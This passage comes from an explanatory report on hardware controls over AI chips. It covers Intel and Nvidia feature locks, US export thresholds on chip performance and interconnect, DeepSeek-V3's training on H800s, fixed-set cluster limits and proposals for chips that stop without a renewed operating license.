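A customer who defeated the lock would have saved the price of the upgrade. But the processor worked fully without the accelerators, so less was at stake than with a mainframe. A customer who paid once for permanent activation also did not have to report to Intel afterward. The costs of the scheme included the silicon for accelerators that some buyers never activated, and the ordering and installation systems that Intel and the server makers had to maintain.

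Intel appears to have discontinued On Demand. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the project's software repository in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. The newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. Intel's *Product Change Notification* (2026) records that the company stopped taking orders for some fourth-generation Xeons in September 2025. A support page that Intel last reviewed in February 2026 still lists On Demand accelerators for the fifth generation, so the scheme continues in older chips.

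Reports on the end of Intel's scheme attribute it to unpopularity, and none describes a security failure. Customers disliked paying to unlock circuits in a processor they already owned, and Tom's Hardware doubts that the scheme was ever widely adopted. Customers had reacted the same way about 15 years earlier, when Intel sold codes that unlocked extra cache memory and another feature on a single processor model. Intel quickly dropped that scheme too, according to TechRadar.

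### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

In early 2021, Nvidia tried to keep cryptocurrency miners from buying its new graphics card, the RTX 3060. Owners of graphics cards could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by mining, which meant performing enormous numbers of calculations called hashes, and miners were competing with video game players for the same cards. Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that Nvidia would make the RTX 3060 less attractive to miners and sell them a separate line of mining products.

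The card's driver, the software that a computer uses to control it, checked for characteristic features of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the mining speed by about half when it found them. Games and other programs were supposed to run normally. Recognizing one published algorithm is a much narrower task than distinguishing AI training from every other use of a chip.

An owner can replace a driver, so Nvidia tied the driver to the rest of the card. The company told PC Gamer that a "secure handshake" linked the driver, the firmware and the chip. In such a handshake, components check one another before they work together, so changing one of them is not enough to remove the limit. Nvidia first said, as reported in PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, that nobody could hack the software to remove the limit. It then claimed only that "end users"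 could not remove it.

Miners had a lot to gain by getting around the limit, because removing it from a card that mines at half speed is worth as much as buying a second restricted card. Nvidia's alternative, a line of dedicated mining cards, was not very tempting. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, the fastest of these would perform 86 million hashes a second on 320 watts, while an unrestricted RTX 3080 gaming card managed 98 million on 224 watts. AnandTech thought the mining card would make financial sense only if it was very cheap, at around $600.

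A few weeks after the launch, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit in some configurations. Because this was Nvidia's own mistake, it is poor evidence of how well the handshake would have resisted an attack.

Nvidia persisted, halving the mining speed of newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labeled "Lite Hash Rate", according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reported that the company had promised in February not to slow cards it had already sold. This was fair to the cards' owners, but it left existing mining operations unaffected.

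The limit probably added little to the cost of each card, since it used a driver, firmware and a chip that the card needed anyway. But Nvidia had little control over miners once they had their cards, because they had no service contract to lose and nobody audited them. It kept publishing drivers, which players might want for new games, but a miner running the same calculation all day had much less use for updates.

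### Customers who need the vendor

IBM's restrictions have lasted longest, although a customer could save far more by defeating them than by unlocking an Intel accelerator. Better engineering may be part of the reason, but the business relationship matters at least as much. IBM's customers get a discount or flexibility for accepting the limit, and they depend on the company for repairs and fixes for as long as they run the machine. Under these conditions a restriction is cheap to operate, because the technical controls only have to prevent casual overuse and keep an accurate record, and IBM can rely on the contract for everything else.

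Some buyers of AI chips are in a similar position. A cloud company that wants repairs, software updates and a place in the queue for the next generation of chips has good reason not to tamper with a restriction. A buyer who obtained the chips through a front company, or a government that expects its supplier to cut it off anyway, has no such relationship to protect. None of the three companies designed its restriction mainly to withstand such owners, and their commercial experience does not show that the restrictions could.

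Vendors also lose little by discovering a breach late. If an IBM customer uses too much capacity, IBM can bill for the excess and be no worse off. A regulator who learns that someone has used restricted chips to train a prohibited model cannot undo the training.

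## Limits on chip speed and on connections between chips, from 2022

In October 2022 the US government tried to prevent unwanted training runs by restricting the design of chips exported to China. Its new export rule limited how fast a chip could both calculate and exchange data with other chips. Nobody had to monitor the buyer afterward, because the limit was built into the chip.

### Chips that were both fast and well connected

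The older controls on complete computers stayed in force, but the new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied to single chips. An exporter needed a license to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. First, its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, was at least 4,800. BIS refined this measure a year later and named it total processing performance (TPP). Second, the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions but not traffic with its memory. BIS said it would presume against granting most licenses.

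Nvidia's A100 only just met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 easily exceeded them. An equally fast chip with slower links remained legal to sell, presumably because it would be less useful in a large cluster.

The rule also restricted parts for supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that it meant thousands of processor cores in one place, joined by a high-speed interconnect, not computers linked over the internet. The definition covered the clusters that the old limits on individual machines had missed, but it relied on exporters to know what their customers were building. One commenter noted that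 an operator could start below the threshold and quietly upgrade with other suppliers' parts. BIS answered that exporters should weigh whatever information reached them in the normal course of business, and that it did not expect a signed statement from every computer user in China.

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links. The link speed fell from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The rule also covered chips that could be programmed to reach the threshold, so limiting the speed with a setting that the buyer could change would not have been enough. Nvidia said that the A800 could not be programmed to exceed the limit.

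In March 2023 Nvidia announced the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower links between chips, for export to China. The cloud divisions of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recommended their services to Chinese startups building large language models. Slower links should have hindered the training of such models more than any other work.

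### DeepSeek-V3 and the slower links

The best evidence of the effect of the slower links comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, the internal numbers set during training. The main stage of training covered 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and took less than two months. All the stages together used 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, not counting earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek rated V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the leading American models.

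*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek staff, explains how the company adapted the model to its hardware. Nvidia had reduced the speed of NVLink, which connects the eight chips inside one machine, from 900 gigabytes per second on the H100 to 400 on the H800, counting both directions. A separate network connects the machines and carries 50 gigabytes per second per chip in each direction, about a quarter of what the reduced NVLink can carry each way. The change to NVLink did not slow this network, which was already the slowest connection in the cluster.

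DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, which splits individual calculations across several chips and so needs very fast links. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few specialized parts of the model, called experts, and uses 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters. This design reduces arithmetic but requires more communication, because the system has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts. DeepSeek limited how many machines each token could be sent to. It also arranged the work so that a chip could exchange data for one batch while calculating on another, and nearly all of the communication overlapped with calculation. The main drawback was that 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip handled communication instead of the model's arithmetic, though an H100 cluster would also have needed some units for this.

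A rough calculation suggests that DeepSeek's training run was about as efficient as usual. Zhao and colleagues put the training computation at 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 operations for 14.8 trillion tokens. Dividing by the chip-hours of the main stage gives about 390 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is 39 percent of its 16-bit peak and close to the usual 40 percent. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, so the run might have been more efficient with better connections between chips. No one has published results from the same run on H100s for comparison.

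DeepSeek therefore had to do extra engineering work because of the slower links, and probably lost some speed, but it was still able to train a leading model. Developers with less skill in low-level software may have lost more, though they could learn from DeepSeek's published methods.

### From connections to density

BIS had dropped the connection test more than a year before DeepSeek released V3. By October 2023 BIS had learned that some chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, a press release from that month, also cites public comments and recent technological developments. Some of the comments were about measurement. One company asked how to calculate a transfer rate over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, and another noted that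 the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". (In one reply to commenters, BIS wrote that it was keeping the transfer-rate test, but the new thresholds do not include one.)

From November 2023, any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license, regardless of how fast its links were. This ended new sales of the A800 and H800 to China, though buyers could keep using the ones they had. Under a limit on speed alone, customers could still have bought a larger number of smaller chips with the same combined power. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters.

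| Requirement for data center chips | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| License | 4,800 or more | Any |
| License | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notification | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Notification | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP of 1,600, for example, needs a license if its area is less than about 270 square millimeters. The manufacturer can avoid the license requirement by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but silicon is expensive. So even when the density test does not prevent a sale, it raises the chip's cost per unit of computing power.

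An exporter of chips in the notification range informs BIS, which decides within 25 days whether the sale needs a license. This resembles the ten-day notification system for computers that Congress created in 1997. BIS exempted chips below 4,800 that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centers, and asked for notification for faster chips of this kind, such as a few high-end gaming products.

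Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fitted these thresholds closely. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip of that speed would have needed a notification. The rule no longer limited connection speed and had never limited memory speed. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 the full connection speed of 900 gigabytes per second and faster memory than the H100's.

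| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s, both directions) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 |

The H20 suited inference better than training because its memory was strong but its arithmetic speed was only about 15 percent of an H100's. During inference, a model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read a lot of data from memory but does little arithmetic on it. Zhao and colleagues explain that memory access then becomes the main bottleneck. In training, the chip processes many tokens together and uses each number it reads many times, so arithmetic speed matters more.

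That result was reasonable for a rule aimed at training, but developers had also begun to use inference to make models more capable. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 and other chips that matched its memory or link speed. The government was again restricting chips based on their connections, until the policy changed to quotas on a faster chip, the H200.

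### A fixed set of chips

The rules of 2022 and 2023 gave every chip the same limit, regardless of how many the buyer wanted. In the 2023 rule, BIS asked for technical ways to restrict only large clusters and suggested that products with such a limit could be exempt from the controls. It also asked when these products could reach the market, what they would cost, and whether anyone would buy them.

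Its example was a product containing up to 256 AI chips with their ordinary processors and network cards. These would communicate with one another at full speed, but data entering the group, leaving it, or both would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second. Limiting one direction might be enough, because groups of chips that train a model together have to both send and receive data. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed the idea in 2024 under the name "fixed set". According to Ansari, their version would allow fast connections only between chips authorized in advance.

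A fixed set partly answers the old objection to restricting network equipment, that other countries sell it cheaply. If the chips themselves can't send data quickly to chips outside the set, a foreign network switch won't speed up the connection.

For this to work, each chip must be able to recognize the others in its group. BIS suggested cryptographic signatures, with the secret keys held in a tamperproof part of each chip called a root of trust. BIS left the details open, but a system of this kind would normally work as follows:

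1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and a matching public key, which others can use to check its signatures.
2. When it assembles a product, the manufacturer lists the public keys of all the chips in the group, signs the list, and stores it on every chip.
3. When two chips connect, each sends the other a random number. The other signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
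4. Each chip checks the signature against its list. If the signature belongs to a member of the group, the link runs at full speed, and otherwise the chip keeps it at the low limit.

The random number prevents an outsider from replaying an old answer. The network cards also have to take part, because most traffic leaves the group through them. Repairs would add some work, because a replacement chip would not be on the list and the manufacturer would have to issue a new list.

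The H100 already has some of the required parts. It has secret keys fixed in the hardware at manufacture, accepts only signed firmware, and has fast NVLink connections within a group. It lacks a limit on communication outside the group. Ansari considers it more practical in the near term to limit cluster size through the equipment around the chips, which requires no new chip. However, the buyer usually controls that equipment.

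### What 1 gigabyte per second would do

In the simplest method of training on many chips, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the groups exchange the adjustments they have calculated, so that all the copies stay the same. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one full exchange is 140 gigabytes.

Sending 140 gigabytes of data takes 140 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second, and about 0.16 seconds at 900 gigabytes per second, the one-way speed of the links in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. A training run with 100,000 such exchanges would spend 162 days on them at the slower speed and a little over four hours at the faster one. Real systems divide and overlap the exchanges in more complicated ways, but scheduling alone cannot make up for a 900-fold difference.

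Within a single group, training would be as fast as before, so 256 H100s could still perform 10^25 operations in a little over three years. BIS's example defines a group by the number of chips rather than their performance, so a group of chips twice as fast would need half the time. A limit written this way would loosen with every new generation of chips unless regulators made the groups smaller or defined them by aggregate TPP.

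### Harm to permitted work

Large-scale inference also needs fast links between chips. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if each of DeepSeek-V3's experts is on its own chip, links of 50 gigabytes per second allow at most 67 tokens per second for each user, and links of 900 gigabytes per second allow about 1,200. Real systems are slower than these theoretical limits. Even if each chip has 1 gigabyte per second to itself, the same formula gives about 1.4 tokens per second, which is slower than most people read.

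Whether the restriction would do this kind of harm depends on the size of the group. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek uses units of 32 H800s to process users' prompts and units of 144 to write the answers. One of each would fit inside a group of 256. Prompts and answers are short texts, so they could easily pass through the slow outside connection. Loading a new copy of V3 into the group, at one byte per parameter, would take about 11 minutes if the limit applied to incoming data, which is only a nuisance.

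If groups were limited to 64 chips, DeepSeek would have to redesign its service or accept much slower answers. Larger groups would avoid this but also allow more training. Inference and training use the same fast links, so no group size is ideal for both allowing inference and restricting training.

Scientific computing would probably suffer more. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and the chip that calculates one block needs the latest values from neighboring blocks at every time step. A simulation too large for one group would spend much of its time waiting for data, as a training run would. Scientists who used Nvidia's export chips were already at a disadvantage, because the H800 was slower than the H100 on 64-bit numbers, the precision that many simulations need and AI training does not. A regulator could authorize larger groups for laboratories it trusted, but it would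 then have to check how they were used, as with the earlier weather supercomputers.

### Training with less communication

Researchers have commercial reasons to develop training methods that need less communication, since fast networks are expensive and a company may not find enough electricity for all its chips in one place. In low-communication training, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining results, and compresses the data it sends. The copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse or training longer.

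Ansari reports that by April 2026 startups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using machines on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. In the run for one such model, INTELLECT-1, chips on three continents still spent about 83 percent of their time computing, so the lost time was modest at that size.

Ten billion parameters is small, however. DeepSeek-V3 has 67 times as many and was trained in a single cluster. The internet runs show that developers can train a useful language model without fast links, but not that they could train a leading one that way. Larger models have more data to exchange, but they also take longer to calculate each step, which leaves more time for the exchange. Ansari cites Ramiah and colleagues, who propose other hardware limits on AI training and warn that rapid progress in distributed methods makes the long-term value of network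 restrictions increasingly questionable.

The restriction would constrain some buyers for longer than others. A company that rents out chips or serves a finished model has little reason to develop unusual training methods, and would probably accept a fixed set of chips if the alternative were none. A well-funded laboratory that wanted to train a leading model would have the strongest reason to adapt. DeepSeek's experience with the H800 suggests that a skilled laboratory can adapt quickly to a moderate reduction in connection speed, but a limit of 1 gigabyte per second would be far harsher than the H800's, so that experience does not show that a laboratory could adapt to it.

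BIS offered 1 gigabyte per second only as an example. According to Ansari, no published study had calculated, as of April 2026, what link speed would prevent the largest training runs without restricting legitimate high-performance computing. That speed will also change as training methods improve. If a manufacturer fixes the limit permanently in the hardware, a regulator cannot tighten it on chips already sold, but a chip that has to renew an operating license could receive a stricter limit with its next license.

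## Chips that stop without a renewed license, from 2024

An operating license is a small signed file that a chip reads repeatedly while it runs, unlike an export license, which officials grant once for a shipment. Each operating license permits a limited amount of work before it expires, and the issuer can reduce that amount or refuse permission at the next renewal. Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip can check a license without connecting to the issuer. RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), both American research institutes, proposed it for AI chips in 2024.

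The proposal addressed a gap in export controls. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) noted that no widely deployed technology could prevent an unauthorized owner from using an AI chip after export. There were commercial precedents, such as Intel On Demand, which used licenses to unlock processor features. But an Intel processor without a license still worked as an ordinary processor, while an AI chip under offline licensing would do little or nothing without a valid license.

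### From random number to allowance

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide such a system into three parts. The license states how much work the chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. In the version that Petrie (2025) describes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a renewal works as follows:

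1. The chip generates a fresh random number and sends it out as a request.
2. The owner passes the request to the licensor, which might be a national regulator or a group of governments.
3. If the licensor approves, it uses its secret key to sign a license that is valid only for that random number.
4. The owner loads the license onto the chip. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, and checks that the license matches its latest request.
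5. If both checks succeed, the chip adds a set allowance to its counter.
6. Each operation reduces the counter by one. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another license.

The random number prevents reuse. Without it, an owner could save a genuine license and load it again whenever the allowance ran out, and the signature would still be valid because nobody had altered the file. The chip rejects an old license because its random number doesn't match the chip's current one. Petrie suggests random numbers of 128 bits. Even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one would be about 1 in 10^25.

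The chip needs its licensor only at renewal and otherwise relies on its own counter. The owner can therefore send renewal requests by email or through a website, or carry them on a storage device if the data center is isolated from the internet for security. A remote "off" signal would be much less reliable, because a smuggler could block it by keeping the chip offline. A chip with an expiring license stops when the license runs out, whether the licensor refused to renew it or the chip was cut off from the licensor. Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch", after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

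A licensor cannot take back an allowance it has already issued, so a chip with enough left for 30 days can run for 30 days after the licensor decides to stop it. Shorter allowances would give the licensor quicker control but leave the owner less time to deal with a broken connection or a delayed approval, so Petrie recommends licenses that last for days. The counter also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a data center that lost power would need a new license for every chip before it could go back to work.

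Petrie's chips stop completely at zero. In RAND's scheme, according to Ansari, an unlicensed chip slows to 1 percent of normal performance. The owner could still run tests and small programs, but 100,000 unlicensed chips would together have only the power of 1,000 licensed ones. O'Gara and colleagues also consider throttling a single function, such as transfers to memory. Ma and Forzani simulated several such partial slowdowns in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) and found they would need very little extra circuitry.

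### A version in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal system that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. The system normally does not use the random number. Each license names one chip and carries a serial number and an allowance. The chip accepts a license only if its serial number is higher than the last one used, and then permanently records the new number. This prevents reuse as long as the owner cannot alter the record. For chips that have no secure place to store the record, Petrie uses random requests instead.

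The allowance is a number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Counting them shows roughly how long a chip has been running but little about what it has calculated. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them, and because the aim was to switch chips on or off, not to ration operations. The paper's example license allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little over six days at 1.8 billion cycles a second, about the speed of an H100.

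The design depends on three security features:

- **Firmware verification**, so that the chip runs only firmware signed by its manufacturer.
- **Rollback protection**, so that the owner cannot reinstall an older signed version that lacks the restriction.
- **Secure permanent memory**, which holds the chip's identity and the record of used licenses, and which the owner cannot rewrite.

Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 has all three, but could not tell how much of its secure memory is free. A chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits, and each license would permanently use one. With 100 free bits and a working life of five years, each license would have to last at least 18 days on average. The amount of free memory would therefore limit how quickly a regulator could cut the chip off.

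Owners could also stockpile licenses with serial numbers, since these are not tied to a particular request, and use them after the licensor stopped issuing new ones. Petrie proposes that the licensor issue more licenses only after receiving an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. The random-number version avoids the problem because each license works only for the chip's current request.

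Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and could put the system on chips within a year. This would probably be simpler than building Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining, because the firmware would not need to recognize any type of job. The estimate is rough, since Petrie lacked access to the chips' internal designs and says the difficulty depends on them.

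The great advantage of firmware is that it can be updated on chips customers already have, but the customers must install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them to or make the update a condition of favorable treatment in future chip purchases, and that manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Those incentives would work on a cloud company that buys chips every year, but not on someone with smuggled chips, who has no warranty and won't apply for an export license.

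### Counters already on the chip

A licensor that wants to limit operations, not just running time, needs a different meter. The H100's performance counters already track operations, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption, and traffic with other chips and the host computer. According to Ansari, a manufacturer could adapt these counters by adding logic that compares the counts with a maximum set in the license.

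Counting several kinds of chip activity would give regulators some choice about which work to restrict. According to O'Gara and colleagues, use of the floating-point units indicates high-accuracy matrix multiplication, for example, while traffic between chips indicates training or inference spread across several of them. A license that limited only the traffic between chips would hardly affect a researcher using one chip. Having several counts would also make tampering easier to notice. If a chip draws full power and moves a lot of data but reports few operations, something is probably wrong with the meter.

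Reusing the counters is the cheapest way to meter operations because they are already on the chip. But firmware interfaces give access to them, so Ansari would use them in the near term for domestic rules, where providers cooperate, and rely on a separate sealed processor for international agreements. A licensing system also needs something to check the license and something to slow the chip down, and at first both would probably be firmware.

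### Thousands of small off-switches

If firmware alone decides whether a chip may run, a single flaw could unlock every chip of the same model. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the decision over thousands of "security blocks" in each chip's circuits. Each block generates its own random number, checks its own license and keeps its own counter. It also performs a small task the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. If its allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing the task and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them.

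In the main design, the blocks contain no secrets, because checking a signature requires only the licensor's public key, which the manufacturer builds into the circuit. The random number comes from a small oscillating circuit that can be built with as few as 70 transistors. Nearly all the rest of the block is the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block.

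Ten thousand blocks would therefore contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie's figure is correct as a share of transistors, and also as a share of the chip's area if the blocks are packed as tightly as everything else. It leaves out the circuits that collect the requests and deliver the licenses, but even if those doubled the total, the silicon would cost little. Design and testing would probably cost more, because engineers would have to fit the blocks into circuits tuned for speed and make sure that no faulty block stopped a customer's chip. Petrie suggests putting the blocks where a small delay in the signals would not slow the chip.

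This design would require a new generation of chips, because a manufacturer can't add circuits to a chip after making it.

### What a monthly allowance adds up to

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, about what an H100 achieves at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak. In thirty days, or about 2.6 million seconds, it performs about 10^21 operations. A licensor could issue that amount as a monthly allowance, and an honest owner would never notice the limit.

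A thousand such chips perform 4 × 10^17 operations per second. They would reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, after 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. Each chip would need ten monthly licenses in that time, so the licensor would have nine chances to ask questions or refuse renewal. But 10,000 chips with the same allowance per chip would reach that total in 29 days, before the first renewal and without any chip exceeding its allowance.

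Making the allowance smaller does not solve this. To keep 10,000 chips below 10^25 operations for a whole year, the licensor would have to limit each chip to 10^21 operations a year. The chips would sit idle for eleven months out of twelve, whether their owner was training a large model or running a translation service. An owner with 20,000 chips could still exceed 10^25 operations.

The licensor needs to know which chips are working together. A license for a single chip does not show this, and a list of who owns which chips is a poor guide, because one company may run hundreds of unrelated jobs while two others pool their chips for a single job. O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypting the connections between chips, which could help verify which ones form a cluster and, if regulations required it, limit how many can connect.

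Without information about clusters, offline licensing controls who may use a chip and until when, but not how large a model its owner can train. The fixed set, which allows fast connections only within an authorized group, would partly address this. If groups contained at most 256 of these chips, one group would perform less than 3 × 10^23 operations a month, so it would need about three years of license renewals to reach 10^25. Owners could still combine several groups by using training methods that need little communication, at some loss of efficiency.

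### Readiness in 2026

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argues that AI chips already have some of the necessary parts, and that the main difficulty is protecting them from an owner with physical access. Ansari cites an estimate from CNAS researchers that development would take 18 months to 4 years and that the feature would take 4 more years to spread. CNAS recommends starting with firmware licenses on chips exported to places where diversion is likely, then making chips on which tampering leaves traces, and only later trying to make them tamper-proof.

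Ansari's own ratings, from April 2026, use a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or commercial systems exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts without a clear way to build them. The ratings that bear on licensing are as follows:

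| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Licenses for large training runs, based on reports to a regulator | Currently deployable |
| The same licenses, enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Periodic signed authorization of a chip | Near-term with existing commercial security; requires R&D to resist hostile states |
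| Slowing or disabling a chip remotely | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Training runs that need signatures from several parties | Speculative |

The political rating reflects an objection from governments that buy chips abroad, since whoever can withhold licenses can shut down another country's data centers. Ansari compiled the ratings from published work and chose the more cautious one where sources disagreed, so a manufacturer that has kept its work private may be further along than the table suggests.

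Little hardware had appeared in public by late 2026. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, came closest with a tiny off-switch, tested as a circuit design on two graphics processor platforms, but the switch responds to a shut-off message, not an expired license. Ma and Forzani wrote in July 2026 that enforcement mechanisms remained largely policy proposals. Petrie's one-year estimate for firmware was two years old by then, and the delay probably has more to do with incentives than engineering. A manufacturer that adds the restriction voluntarily gives customers a reason to prefer a competitor's chips. CNAS proposes to change this by promising exporters easier access to foreign markets if their chips have the security features.

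Nvidia has instead deployed Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips. The company said in late 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data center chips. It is useful groundwork for licensing, because a licensor would also want to know which chips a customer has and where, but reporting that a chip has moved does not stop it from running.

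### Issuing the licenses

If a million chips renewed weekly, a licensor would have to issue about 140,000 licenses a day. Licensing each embedded block separately would multiply that number. Petrie's calculations assume two licenses a day for each block, so a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. That would take substantial computing power but is feasible. The licenses could still be delivered offline, because a typical signature of this kind is 64 bytes. One renewal for a data center with 100,000 such chips would total 64 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

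Deciding who should get the licenses is harder to automate. In the early 2000s, the Commerce Department did post-shipment checks on only 6 percent of its export licenses for countries of concern. It could not have reviewed every chip each week, and no agency could today. Officials would instead approve an owner, perhaps once a year, and a computer would renew the licenses for all the owner's chips until someone told it to stop. Petrie expects owners to tolerate this, since most AI chips belong to large companies that can automate their side too. Petrie would leave the decisions to regulators, because a manufacturer might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity, but would let the manufacturer's servers deliver the licenses.

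Automatic renewal makes the system cheap, but a license then proves very little about the chip's user. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips, kept them in a data center there long enough to deceive inspectors, and then sent them to China. Under offline licensing, the shell company would have had to keep requesting licenses for chips it no longer had. That would have created a continuing false record, and the chips would have stopped soon after anyone discovered that they were missing. But someone would still have had to inspect the data center again or verify the chips' location in some other way. A thief with no approved company to request licenses could use stolen chips only until their allowance ran out.

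Renewal can also be useful without the licensor having to judge the owner. CNAS points out that a licensor can refuse to renew until the owner installs the latest security fixes. An owner who has found a useful flaw in an ordinary chip can decline the update, but a chip that needs a license would stop once its allowance ran out, unless the flaw affected the licensing system.

O'Gara and colleagues leave several administrative questions open, including how much work each license should permit, who should issue licenses and how several governments could do so jointly. The answers affect how much disruption innocent users would face. A regulator that wanted to be able to stop a dangerous training run within a day would have to issue daily allowances. Any failure of its own systems lasting more than a day would then shut down everyone's chips, including those of hospitals and banks.

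### Chips already in use

Manufacturers are selling more and more chips without this feature. O'Gara and colleagues therefore consider methods that work on existing chips especially valuable, and those that need major changes to chip design less promising. Firmware licensing could cover some existing chips, which would reduce the need for inspectors. For older chips that lack built-in security, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how countries could enforce an international AI agreement, suggests measures outside the chip. Inspectors would at first have continuing access to the hardware, and operators would switch off any of it that nobody could verify.

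As sales grew, the old chips would gradually matter less. If the amount of computing power sold doubled every year, chips from the latest four years would account for about 94 percent of all the computing power ever sold, so four years is a reasonable guess for how long the feature would take to spread. But the old chips would remain as capable as before, and a thousand unlicensed H100s could still reach 10^25 operations in 290 days.

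No US law requires operating licenses for chips. In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent them from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 and cosponsored by Foster, deals with chips' location. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the act would not allow anyone to disable a diverted chip.

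Even tracking met resistance. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, though they put nothing in writing. Their reported assurance did not cover operating licenses. Those are a bigger change because a mistake would stop a customer's work.

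Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the license before it could connect. If Congress passed the bill that year and manufacturers began work at once, development would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years and replacement an estimated 4 more, so hardware licensing would become widespread between 2032 and 2035. A firmware version could arrive several years sooner, but only on chips whose owners were willing to install it.

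## Telling permitted work from prohibited work

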